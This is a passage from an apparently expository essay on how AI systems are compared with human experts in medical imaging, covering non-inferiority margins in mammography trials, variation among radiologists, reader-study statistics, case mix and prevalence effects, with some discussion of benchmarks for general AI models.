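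Investigators have used the same figure for other diseases. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, a 2026 evaluation of three AI models on Japanese chest X-rays, allowed a shortfall of 5 points, although the first human readers detected only 59.3% of the abnormalities. All three models detected more than the humans, so the margin again did not decide the result. Still, 5 points seems to be becoming a convention, and EMA warns in its existing guideline, which its new draft will replace, that no single rule covers every clinical situation.

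### Relative margins and the ScreenTrustCAD trial

A relative margin limits the loss to a proportion of the comparator's result. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) used one in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and Lunit's AI independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three saw something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. The investigators could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found. They allowed a 15% relative reduction in the number of cancers found.

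Two radiologists found 250 cancers, so a 15% reduction would have meant missing about 37. One radiologist with AI found 261, a ratio of 1.04 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.09, so the main result would have passed almost any margin. AI alone found 246, a ratio of 0.98 with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04. This passes a 15% or 10% margin but not a 5% one, so the choice of margin matters much more for the claim that AI alone can replace two radiologists.

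Dembrower and colleagues based the 15% on earlier research, in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. Presumably, they reasoned that women already face a difference of this size depending on who reads their mammograms. But the variation among radiologists does not establish how much loss is acceptable, since a hospital would not knowingly replace its best radiologists with its worst. The gap also concerns individual radiologists, while the trial's comparator was a pair, in which the second reader can catch what the first misses.

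Relative margins can also sound smaller than they are. If sensitivity is 90%, a 15% relative loss is 13.5 percentage points, which would raise missed cancers from 10 to 23.5 per 100 cancers. By contrast, a 15% relative increase in missed cancers would raise them only to 11.5. A protocol that gives a percentage should therefore specify what it is a percentage of, and preferably express it as additional errors per 10,000 people tested.

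### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial, the largest randomized test of AI in breast screening, used a relative margin on missed cancers. It randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by Transpara, an AI system made by ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks.

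The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next screening round (or within two years, for women who had no further round). This is a good outcome for a margin because each interval cancer harms a patient, or at least is a missed opportunity to treat her earlier. According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial would succeed if the rate with AI was "not more than 20% larger" than without it. The registration gave the reason as "the interplay of number of interval cancers and workload", but didn't include a calculation of how many extra cancers the saved work would justify. This seems to be the kind of allowance for an expected advantage that EMA's draft would not accept in a drug trial, although the AI later reduced the radiologists' reading work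 by 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Success required the whole interval to lie below 1.20, so the AI-supported process narrowly passed.

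The trial met its margin only narrowly. The AI group had 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women, and the comparison group had 93 among 52,872. A standard approximation from these counts reproduces the published interval. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the same calculation would put the upper limit at 1.21, and the trial would have missed its margin. With 93 in each group, the limit would have been about 1.33. So with this few interval cancers, an AI-supported process exactly as good as double reading would have passed less than a quarter of the time. The trial passed because the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the comparison group, whether because the AI-supported process was better or by chance.

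Non-inferiority here means that the data rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% increase, and an 18% increase would be about 32 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women.

Much of the publicity reported a fall in interval cancers as established. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces text from *The Lancet*, said that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) put the 12% reduction in its headline. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* said that there were 12% fewer interval cancers, which accurately describes the women in the trial. But 12% is only the point estimate of the effect for women in general,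 and with a p-value of 0.41 the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

Gommers and colleagues were more careful in the paper itself, writing that the study "was not powered to show superiority". Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quoted this sentence after stating the 12% reduction without qualification. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the reduction nonsignificant.

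The trial provides better evidence that AI improves sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity also rises when screening finds more cancers, even if it misses just as many. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group without AI, and this difference accounts for most of the improvement. A fall in interval cancers would be more direct evidence that women benefit, but the trial doesn't establish whether AI reduces them.

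### How small losses add up

A margin limits the loss in one comparison, but losses can accumulate if each new system only has to be non-inferior to the last accepted one. Drug-trial researchers call this biocreep. Suppose radiologists find 90% of cancers and a hospital accepts an AI that finds 85%, using a 5-point margin. A second AI that is non-inferior to the first could find 80%, and a third 75%. Every system would have passed its test, yet the third would be 15 points below the radiologists. With MASAI's margin, which allows a 20% relative increase in interval cancers, three steps could raise their rate by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73).

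The full 15-point loss is unlikely, since a system that is really 5 points worse than its comparator has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing each time. Smaller losses are much more likely to pass. In studies precise enough to have an interval of ±2 points, a system that is really 2 points worse than its comparator would pass about 84% of the time. Three such systems in a row, each compared with the one before, would all pass about 58% of the time. The third would then be 6 points worse than the radiologists, which is more than the original 5-point margin.

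The standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. For some imaging software, FDA accepts a direct comparison with a similar device already on the market. Comparisons with current practice can also drift, because practice changes. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening, so a future trial there might compare a new system with radiologists who already use AI.

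Evaluators can prevent the drift by comparing each new AI with the original radiologists, for example by requiring the third AI to be within 5 points of their 90%, whatever the second one achieved. This is harder when few radiologists still read without AI, or when the patients or equipment in the original study no longer resemble current ones. A hospital could instead keep a set of cases that radiologists read before AI arrived and test each new system on it, or set a fixed minimum sensitivity.

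### Should any shortfall be acceptable?

Some people would object to allowing any shortfall, because a hospital should not adopt a system that might miss more cancers than its doctors do. A wider margin also mostly benefits the hospital, which saves radiologists' time, and the maker, which sells a product, while the harm falls on the woman whose cancer goes unnoticed. FDA's guidance repeats a 1995 policy that seems to support this view, saying it is essential that a new therapy "be as effective as" approved alternatives when a disease is life-threatening.

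Taken literally, the demand sets the margin at zero, so being equally good is not enough. An AI exactly as good as the radiologists would pass only about 2.5% of the time, however large the study. FDA evidently did not read its own policy so strictly, since the reteplase margin allowed almost one additional death per 100 patients even though heart attacks are life-threatening.

Refusing any loss of sensitivity can also mean refusing a large gain elsewhere. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) used past readings to simulate replacing the second reader with AI. For one group of mammograms, sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 87.5%. The interval for the ratio of the two ran from 0.98 to 0.99, so the process with AI was measurably worse at finding cancer, though still within the study's margin. (Under FDA's guidance, too, a drug can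 be non-inferior yet demonstrably less effective.) But the recall rate also fell, from 9.2% to 7.8%. For every 10,000 women screened, using AI would have meant finding roughly one fewer cancer and recalling 140 fewer women. A screening service could reasonably accept or refuse that trade.

The objection also assumes that every patient would otherwise get the human comparator. Warren and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists in the UK, which the Royal College of Radiologists expects to reach 40% by 2028. If a shortage makes some women wait longer or miss a screening round, a slightly less sensitive system might find more cancers overall. However, someone would have to show that this is happening at the hospital in question, because a well-staffed center may not need to accept any loss despite a national shortage.

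The objection is strongest against margins that nobody has justified to patients. EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives about what difference matters, especially where clinical evidence is sparse. Evaluators could also add a second condition that rejects any system demonstrably worse than humans, even one within the margin. This would have excluded the AI process with 87.5% sensitivity. However, a large enough study can detect a trivial loss, so the condition would put systems tested in the most precise studies at a disadvantage.

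### "On par" without a margin

News reports often leave out the margin. AuntMinnie reported that in ScreenTrustCAD, both AI alone and AI with one radiologist were "on par" with two radiologists. Hall (2023), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests AI is Equivalent to Radiologists for Double Reading of Exams*, went further, calling a non-inferiority result "equivalent". Neither article mentioned the 15% margin, so readers could not know that AI would have counted as non-inferior in the trial even if the data were compatible with losing one cancer in eight.

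A reader who has the confidence interval can work out what "on par" could mean. For AI alone, the lower end of the interval was 0.93, so the data rule out losing more than about 7% of the cancers that two radiologists find. The reader can then decide whether a loss of up to 7% would be tolerable. This makes the claim more specific, though it does not replace a test with a margin fixed in advance. If the article gives neither a margin nor an interval, "on par" means only that whoever wrote it thought the two scores looked similar.

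Evaluations of general AI models have the same problem, and it gets worse as scores approach 100%. Suppose a developer reports that its model answers 97% of medical questions correctly, "on par" with doctors at 98%. The gap is only one point, but the model gives wrong answers 50% more often. Over a million questions, that is 10,000 more wrong answers. Whether this is acceptable depends on how harmful the errors are, whether anyone would catch them, and whether the people asking could otherwise have seen a doctor.

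## Variation among human experts, and which human is the standard

"On par with doctors" also leaves open which doctors. In *Standalone CAD*, a chapter of an online textbook on reader studies, Chakraborty reports data on nine radiologists who read the same 200 mammograms. At the same rate of false alarms, they correctly located between 65% and 81% of the cancers. An AI that located 72% would have beaten five of them and lost to four. Its maker could call it slightly better than the average radiologist, who located 71%, and a critic could call it 9 points worse than the best. A rule that accepts an AI if it scores less than 5 points below the standard would still depend on which radiologist is the standard. The AI would need more than 66% if the standard is the average radiologist and more than 76% if it is the best.

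### Why human scores vary

Some radiologists are more skilled than others. Individual radiologists are also inconsistent, and may call the same mammogram suspicious one day and normal the next. Chance in the sample of cases matters too, since a different 200 mammograms might include more of the cancers that a particular radiologist tends to miss.

In the PERFORMS tests of British mammogram readers, the share of readers who miss a tumor varies widely from case to case. In Taib and colleagues' data, 57 of 636 readers failed to flag one woman's tumor. Another woman had three tumors in the same breast, and 446 of 713 readers failed to flag one of them. A test with a few more tumors like that one would lower nearly everyone's score. The other 267 readers flagged it, but because each read the images only once, we can't tell whether they were better readers or just noticed it that day. To find out,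 investigators would have to show the same people the same images again.

Chakraborty writes that a radiologist's own readings vary less than readings by different radiologists, and that detection software varies even less when run repeatedly on the same images. But *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, warns that a generative system can give "wildly different results" when it repeats a task. Evaluators therefore need to run general AI models several times per task, whereas a single run is usually enough for software that reads mammograms.

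### A model for one AI and several readers

The usual way to handle these sources of variation in reader studies is a model that Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published in 1995. They designed it for comparing two kinds of scan that the same doctors read. Chakraborty adapts it to a comparison between one program and a group of J radiologists:

1. Score the program and every radiologist on the same cases with the same measure. Call the program's score θ₀ and the score of radiologist j θⱼ.
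2. Subtract the program's score from each radiologist's, which gives J differences, ψⱼ = θⱼ − θ₀. An unusually hard set of cases lowers both scores, so some of the luck cancels out.
3. Treat each difference as a sum of three parts, ψⱼ = Δ + Rⱼ + εⱼ. Δ is the average lead of all such radiologists over the program on all such cases, which is what the investigators want to know. Rⱼ is how much better or worse radiologist j is than the average radiologist. εⱼ is chance, meaning luck in the cases together with the reader's inconsistency.
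4. Estimate the effect of chance by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating all the differences. This yields two numbers. Var is how much a single ψⱼ would vary from one set of cases to another. Cov is how much the differences would rise and fall together, which they do because everyone reads the same cases and because the same θ₀ is in every difference.
5. Average the differences to estimate Δ. The square of its standard error is S²/J + Cov, where S² is the variance of the J observed differences.

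Chakraborty warns against the shortcut of treating the program's score as a known constant and testing only whether the radiologists' average differs from it, because the program would also have scored differently on other cases.

Statisticians call readers or cases "random" when treating them as a sample from a larger population, and "fixed" when the conclusion concerns only the ones in the study. In the model above, setting Var and Cov to zero makes the cases fixed. According to Hillis and Schartz, if both readers and cases are random, the result applies to similar readers and similar patients. If only the readers are fixed, it applies to similar patients, but only when these particular readers interpret their scans. If only the cases are fixed, it applies to similar readers, but only on these particular scans. A claim that an AI is as good as "radiologists" therefore needs both readers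 and cases to be random. Hillis and Schartz complain that investigators often don't report which analysis they used, so nobody can tell how far the conclusion extends.

### Nine radiologists against detection software

The nine radiologists' data show how much this choice can matter. In 2013, Hupse and colleagues compared the radiologists with detection software on 80 mammograms with a cancerous mass and 120 without, and treated the cases as fixed. Chakraborty later re-analyzed a similar dataset, supplied by one of Hupse's co-authors. For each mammogram, the reader or program marked the most suspicious spot and rated it from 0 to 100. A cancer counted as found only if the mark was close enough to it.

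At the threshold where 20% of healthy cases produced a false alarm, the radiologists located 71.0% of the cancers on average and the software 59.2%, a difference of 0.119. The variance of the nine differences, S², was 0.0028. If the cases are treated as fixed, the standard error is √(0.0028/9), or 0.018, which gives a 95% interval of 0.078 to 0.16 (p = 0.00015). If they are treated as random, we add Cov (0.0031), so the standard error becomes √(0.0028/9 + 0.0031), or 0.058, and the interval is 0.0044 to 0.23 (p = 0.04).

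The fixed-case analysis shows that radiologists like these would beat the software on these 200 mammograms, very probably by at least 8 points. For mammograms in general, the data only just show that the radiologists are better, and their lead could be anything from less than half a point to 23 points.

On another measure, the choice reverses the conclusion:

| Measure | Radiologists' average | Software | Radiologists' lead | 95% interval, cases fixed | 95% interval, cases random |
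|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers located at 5% false alarms | 0.493 | 0.450 | 0.043 | −0.032 to 0.12 | −0.16 to 0.24 |
| Cancers located at 20% false alarms | 0.710 | 0.592 | 0.119 | 0.078 to 0.16 | 0.0044 to 0.23 |
| AUC, ignoring location | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.032 | 0.009 to 0.055 | −0.031 to 0.094 |

The radiologists' AUC was significantly better when the cases were treated as fixed (p = 0.012), but the study detected no difference when the cases were treated as random (p = 0.32). The second analysis is the right one for anyone who wants to use the software on new patients.

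Cov accounts for about 90% of the squared standard error at 20% false alarms, so the number of mammograms limited the study's precision far more than the number of radiologists did. One reason is that chance variation partly averages out across the nine radiologists' scores but can't average out for a single program. With 80 cancers, a score of 59% has a standard error of about 5.5 points by itself, and recruiting more radiologists would not reduce it.

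The same estimates suggest that the radiologists differed in skill much less than their scores, which ranged from 65% to 81%. If all nine had been equally good, their scores would still have varied by chance, with a variance of about Var − Cov, or 0.0053 − 0.0031 = 0.0022. The observed variance was 0.0028, so chance could account for roughly four-fifths of it. Chakraborty's table lists the whole 0.0028 as variance between readers, but under the model this figure also includes chance. Nine people are too few to estimate the split precisely, but the radiologist who scored 81% probably benefited from luck as well as skill.

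Standard software for reader studies requires every reader to use both methods, which doesn't fit a comparison with a single AI. Kooi and colleagues got around this in 2016 by entering their program's ratings four times, once for each of their four radiologists, as though four readers had used it. Chakraborty finds that this workaround gives the correct p-value. But it also produces an estimate of zero variation among the radiologists, so he advises against using its output to plan the size of a later study.

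### Why more cases cannot make up for having few readers

As the number of cases grows, the error due to the choice of cases shrinks toward zero, but the radiologists in the study still differ in skill from those outside it. With unlimited cases, the standard error of the radiologists' average performance would be σ/√J, where J is the number of radiologists in the study and σ is the standard deviation of true skill among all radiologists.

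Suppose σ is 5 percentage points and an AI scores exactly the same as the average of the radiologists in the study. Even with unlimited cases, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±12 points with three radiologists, ±6 with five, and ±4 with nine. Ruling out a shortfall of 5 points would take at least seven radiologists. The interval is so wide with three because they give a poor estimate of both the average and how much radiologists vary.

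This is why three readers were not enough in the MRI example from Hillis and Schartz, even with 2,000 cases. The problem can be worse when doctors are compared with an AI. In the MRI study, the same doctors read both kinds of scan, so their general skill cancelled out, and they added uncertainty only because the difference in performance between the two scans varied from doctor to doctor. A comparison with an AI also depends on the doctors' general skill, so a study that happens to recruit three weak radiologists makes the AI look good.

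Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a conclusion about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed, so the investigators can claim only that the AI is as good as those particular people. That may be enough for a small hospital with three radiologists, but it does not support a manufacturer's claim about the profession.

The reverse also holds. More readers cannot make up for having few cases, which was the weakness of the 2023 PERFORMS study.

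### The average reader

Most comparisons use the average reader as the standard. The best-known early example is *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019), which compared an AI with 101 radiologists on 2,652 examinations, 653 of them with cancer. The images and the radiologists' 28,296 readings came from nine earlier reader studies in seven countries. The AI's AUC was 0.840 and the radiologists' average was 0.814. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.055, so the AI was clearly non-inferior at the study's margin of 0.05 and narrowly missed being superior.

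The result is now mainly of historical interest, because Taib and colleagues found that newer software had a much higher AUC than the average reader. But Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues also reported that the AI's AUC was higher than that of 62 of the 101 radiologists (61.4%), a comparison that many later papers leave out. The other 39 did at least as well as the AI. Chance affects the individual scores, so these are not exactly the 39 best radiologists, but a hospital can learn much more from the percentage than from "comparable to an average breast radiologist".

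The average is a sensible standard when patients would otherwise see a radiologist more or less at random. An AI that matches it would leave the overall number of errors about the same, but some patients would get a better reading and others a worse one, and a hospital whose radiologists are better than average would lose accuracy. The average also depends on who takes part. Taib and colleagues excluded trainee radiologists and included only readers qualified for the British screening program, which requires them to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Including trainees would probably have lowered the human score and made the AI look better.

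### The best reader

The score of the best doctor in a study depends on how many doctors take part. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two doctors will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of nine about 1.5, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If an AI had to match the best doctor in a study, a company could therefore make the standard easier to meet by recruiting fewer doctors. Some people would argue for this standard because software can serve every patient, while the best doctor cannot.

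The top score is also partly due to luck. If chance produced four-fifths of the variance among the nine radiologists, our best guess for the top one on a new set of mammograms would be about 73%, not 81%. An AI required to reach 81% would be held to a score that the radiologist probably could not repeat. The investigators could get a fair estimate by identifying the best radiologist on one set of cases and measuring that person's performance on another.

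### A panel

A panel's combined judgment is usually better than its typical member's, because the members make different mistakes. If three radiologists each detected 80% of cancers and cleared 88% of healthy women, and their errors were unrelated, their majority vote would detect 90% and clear 96%. In practice, radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the gain is smaller.

Variation among human experts can be large enough to change what a comparison means. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covered 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark, where two radiologists read each mammogram and arbitration settles disagreements. It compared an AI with the first reader alone. With its threshold set to match the first readers' specificity, the AI was comparable to them on every measure of accuracy. It flagged 1,273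 of the 2,033 cancers, and the first readers flagged 1,291.

The whole screening process, however, detected 1,476. Its sensitivity was therefore 72.6%, compared with 63.5% for the first readers and 62.6% for the AI. The study is good evidence that the AI performs much like one radiologist, and it might do well as one of the two readers. If it replaced the entire process, the same results suggest that sensitivity could fall by about 10 points. (The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because doctors followed up the women whom the humans recalled, not those whom only the AI would have recalled.)

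The Metaculus tournaments also compare a panel of professional forecasters with a panel of bots. A bot panel that ties with the professional panel could be well ahead of the typical professional, and a single bot could beat the typical professional but still lose to the professional panel.

### The least experienced readers, and a benchmark of 204 radiologists

An AI will often look best when compared with trainees. Trainees are a reasonable standard if the AI would do a trainee's job and a senior doctor would check its work as carefully as a trainee's. Otherwise, comparing the AI with them makes it too easy to claim "radiologist-level" performance.

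*An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI for Routine Radiology* (Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2023) compared eight commercial AI products with 204 radiologists from 11 countries. The cases were ordinary chest X-rays, mammograms, and images from fluorography, a form of chest X-ray that some countries use for screening. Each radiologist chose to read 20, 50 or 80 cases of one type at a time. Overall, the AI had an AUC of 0.87 and the radiologists 0.96. Sensitivity was 71% for the AI and 91% for the radiologists, and specificity was 93% for the AI and 90% for the radiologists.

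Arzamasov and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the AI was "noninferior" to all radiologists on chest X-rays, and to the least experienced radiologists on mammography and fluorography. They based this only on p-values above 0.05. Despite the paper's title, these were not non-inferiority tests, because the null hypothesis was that the AI and the average reader had the same AUC, and the investigators gave no margin. Their analysis also did not account for differences between radiologists.

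The overall results by experience show why this doesn't work:

| Radiologists' experience | Cases | Radiologists' AUC | p-value for the comparison with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 112 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 5 years | 190 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 5 to 10 years | 112 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Over 10 years | 166 | 0.97 | below 0.01 |

If a high p-value meant non-inferiority, the AI would be as good as radiologists with 5 to 10 years of experience but worse than those with 1 to 5 years, who had a lower AUC than the more experienced group. The results probably differ because the comparison with the less experienced group used more cases. In fluorography, the group with 5 to 10 years of experience had an AUC of 1.00 on 12 cases, while the AI had 0.83 on the full set of 162. The p-value was 0.09, so by the same reasoning the AI would be non-inferior to radiologists who made no ranking errors. The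 claim about the least experienced fluorography readers is based on 14 cases, on which their AUC was 0.96.

The chest X-ray claim has more data behind it but is still weak. The AI's AUC was 0.92 and the radiologists' was 0.97 (p = 0.104). A rough interval based on these figures runs from the AI being 0.11 worse to 0.01 better, so the AI would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05.

The paper's conclusions also conflict with one another. In the abstract, Arzamasov and colleagues write both that radiologists were superior to AI on chest X-rays and that AI was noninferior to them. Both can be true when a system is demonstrably worse but within a margin. This study had no margin, and the difference on chest X-rays was not significant. (They may have meant fluorography, where the radiologists had their largest lead.) In the discussion, they write that AI models "outperform novice radiologists",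 but the novices' overall AUC was 0.93 and the AI's was 0.87. The AI was ahead of novices on chest X-rays and novice breast specialists on mammograms, but neither lead was significant.

Finally, the investigators suggest that AI could replace trainees in a first reading. The least experienced group had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 80%. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from a different subset of cases and from thresholds that the investigators chose afterwards. Still, a first reader's main task is to avoid missing disease, and the AI missed 29% of the diseased cases.

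The human scores in this study also came from a kind of panel. For each case, the investigators took the median rating of everyone in the group who had read it, usually at least five people, and calculated the AUC of these medians. Similarly, they averaged the scores of the AI products. They propose using the results for "the average radiologist" as targets for AI, and even as thresholds in acceptance tests. But a median of many opinions is probably more accurate than a typical radiologist's. A hospital that adopted these figures would set a standard that many of its own radiologists might fail, while believing it had asked only for average performance.

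### Which human in tests of general AI

Developers of general AI models face the same choice, with less agreement about who counts as an expert. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well models choose and interpret machine-learning experiments, which is part of what researchers call "research taste". A model or a human expert proposes experiments for one of eight tasks, and a separate AI agent writes the code and runs them, using up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

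The main result is a ratio of computing time. If the human baseline needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its lead in the quality of final results was much smaller. It improved on a deliberately weak starting solution 1.14 times as much as the best human did (1.01 to 1.31).

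Comparing a model with the best expert attempt is a harder test than comparing it with the average expert. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 71% of attempts. The 24 attempts average three per task, and the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 80%. The models' scores were not raised in this way, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged each model's six runs per task. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that Opus 5.5 uses computing time better than the average expert of this kind on these tasks. A model that scored slightly below the baseline could also be better than the average expert.

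The result is much weaker evidence that the model beats the best researchers in the field, since two or three people per task are unlikely to include them. It also depends on who took part. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' runs while keeping the human baseline fixed, so the interval does not reflect variation among experts. They also report a "large variance in human performance", so other experts could have produced quite a different baseline. The interval's lower limit is only 1.15. If the human baseline had needed about 15% less computing time, the interval would have reached 1, and the model's lead would no longer have been significant.

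A fixed number of experts per task would make the baseline easier to interpret, because the best of four experts will tend to set a harder standard than the best of two. Reporting the average attempt as well as the best would show whether a model had passed most experts or only an unusually weak group.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a very different baseline for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). They would give the same tests to the AI and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). The tests would cover ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

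Reporting the AI's percentile within a human sample avoids arguments about who is an expert, and is more informative than a pass or fail result. It also does not reward evaluators for recruiting a small sample, as a comparison with the best person would. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They use the 99th percentile as their highest level instead. Even the 99th percentile needs a large sample, since only one person in a sample of 100 would be above it.

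A system exactly at the median on all ten faculties would fully match fewer than half of the people in the sample, because the people who beat it at memory need not be the ones who beat it at reasoning. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on every faculty can match at least half of the sample, which is true for each faculty separately but not necessarily for all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be below the median on all ten. The real figure would be higher because human abilities tend to go together. If a system were at the 99th percentile on every faculty, at most 1% of people would beat it on each one, so at least 90% would not beat it on any of the ten.

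A representative sample of adults is the right standard for testing the claim that an AI has the general abilities of an ordinary adult, but it has little bearing on whether the AI can replace a specialist. If one adult in 5,000 can read mammograms, a sample of 1,000 will probably include nobody who can, and an AI could outperform the whole sample at the task while being far worse than a radiologist. Burnell and colleagues therefore treat their tests as a complement to testing a system on the work it will do.

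## Which cases are in the test: case mix and selection

A test can use the right task and compare an AI with the right people, yet still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose an AI gets 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard cases right, while doctors get 90% and 75% right.

| Cases | AI | Doctors | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | AI, by 5 points |
| Hard | 60% | 75% | Doctors, by 15 points |
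| A test with half easy and half hard cases | 77.5% | 82.5% | Doctors, by 5 points |
| A practice with 90% easy cases | 91.5% | 88.5% | AI, by 3 points |

On each kind of case, the AI system performs the same in the test as in practice, and so do the humans. Only the case mix differs, meaning the proportions of easy, hard, common and rare cases. A hospital that relied on the half-and-half test would reject a system that makes fewer errors than humans on the hospital's own patients.

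### Reweighting the results

Investigators can correct for the case mix if they have separate results for each kind of case. Overall accuracy in practice is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where each a is the accuracy on one kind of case and each w is that kind's share of the cases in practice. For the AI, this gives 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5. We can also work out where the ranking changes. The AI's 5-point lead on easy cases outweighs its 15-point deficit on hard ones once easy cases make up more than three-quarters of the total. The same formula works for sensitivity, with the shares of different kinds of cancer as weights, and for specificity, with the shares of different kinds of healthy patient.

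A test cannot show how an AI performs on a kind of case that the test left out. Suppose an AI beats doctors by 3 percentage points on a test that included no patients with breast implants, but 4% of a hospital's patients have them. If the doctors would get 75% of these cases right and the AI would get them all wrong, the implant cases take 3 points off the AI's overall lead. Its lead on the other 96% of patients adds only 2.9 points, so the AI has no lead overall.

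Categories can also be too broad. If the hard cases are mostly tiny tumors in the test but mostly women with dense breasts in practice, then 60% is the wrong number to put into the formula. Accuracy also counts all errors equally. If the hard cases are the early cancers that doctors can still cure, the doctors' lead on them may matter more than the AI's lead overall.

The formula also assumes that people judge a case the same way regardless of which other cases they read, which is often false.

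### Spectrum bias, enrichment and prevalence effects

Spectrum bias is the error that comes from testing on an incomplete range of patients. FDA describes it as a special form of selection bias in which the study leaves out important subgroups of the people a product is meant for.

Case selection can be extreme when general AI models are tested on medical cases. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, discuss a system that correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. They point out that these cases are selected for being diagnostically extreme. The physicians were also generalists who had to work without search engines or colleagues. The result is good evidence that the system beats such doctors at diagnosing extreme cases under those conditions. But almost none of the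 cases in an ordinary clinic are like these, so the 60-point lead is very little evidence of which would do better there.

Enrichment is the deliberate addition of diseased or difficult cases to a test. It does not necessarily cause spectrum bias, because a test can have a far higher proportion of cancers than occurs in practice and still have the right mix of cancers. Spectrum bias can also occur without enrichment, since a test made up of every patient who came to one hospital last year may lack whole groups of patients that other hospitals see.

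A prevalence effect is a change in how people judge an image caused by how common disease is among the other images they are reading. FDA calls the resulting error "context bias." Software that scores each image separately against a fixed threshold is not affected by prevalence in this way, so enriching the test set with diseased cases can change the human score in a comparison without changing the AI's sensitivity and specificity.

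### Why screening studies have to enrich

Fewer than 1% of women who attend breast screening have cancer. At a rate of 0.8%, each radiologist in a reader study would have to read 12,500 mammograms to see 100 cancers, which is two and a half years' work at the British minimum of 5,000 a year. If half the women in the study have cancer, each radiologist needs to read only 200.

Some results from a test set enriched with cancer cases don't apply to screening. The clearest example is the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are right. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, ran Lunit's software on the mammograms of 758 Swedish women, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. The software flagged 261 of the 379 women with cancer and 15 of the 379 without, so 95% of the women it flagged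 had cancer.

Among 10,000 women of whom 80 had cancer, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 55 women with cancer and 393 without, so only about 12% of its flags would be right. This correction requires only an outside estimate of how common the disease is. Correcting for changes in how the radiologists behave is much harder.

### The evidence on prevalence effects

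If half the mammograms in a set show cancer, a doubtful shadow is more likely to be cancer than in ordinary screening, so it makes sense to call more of the doubtful cases positive. This lower threshold raises both sensitivity and the number of false alarms. Laboratory experiments on visual search find that the proportion of images with a target has a large effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did.

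For a long time, there was little evidence on how prevalence affects doctors. *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011) screened 11,247 abstracts and found only three studies that varied prevalence. In one of them, six radiologists looked for blood clots in the lungs, and their sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% when the share of scans with clots rose from 20% to 60%.

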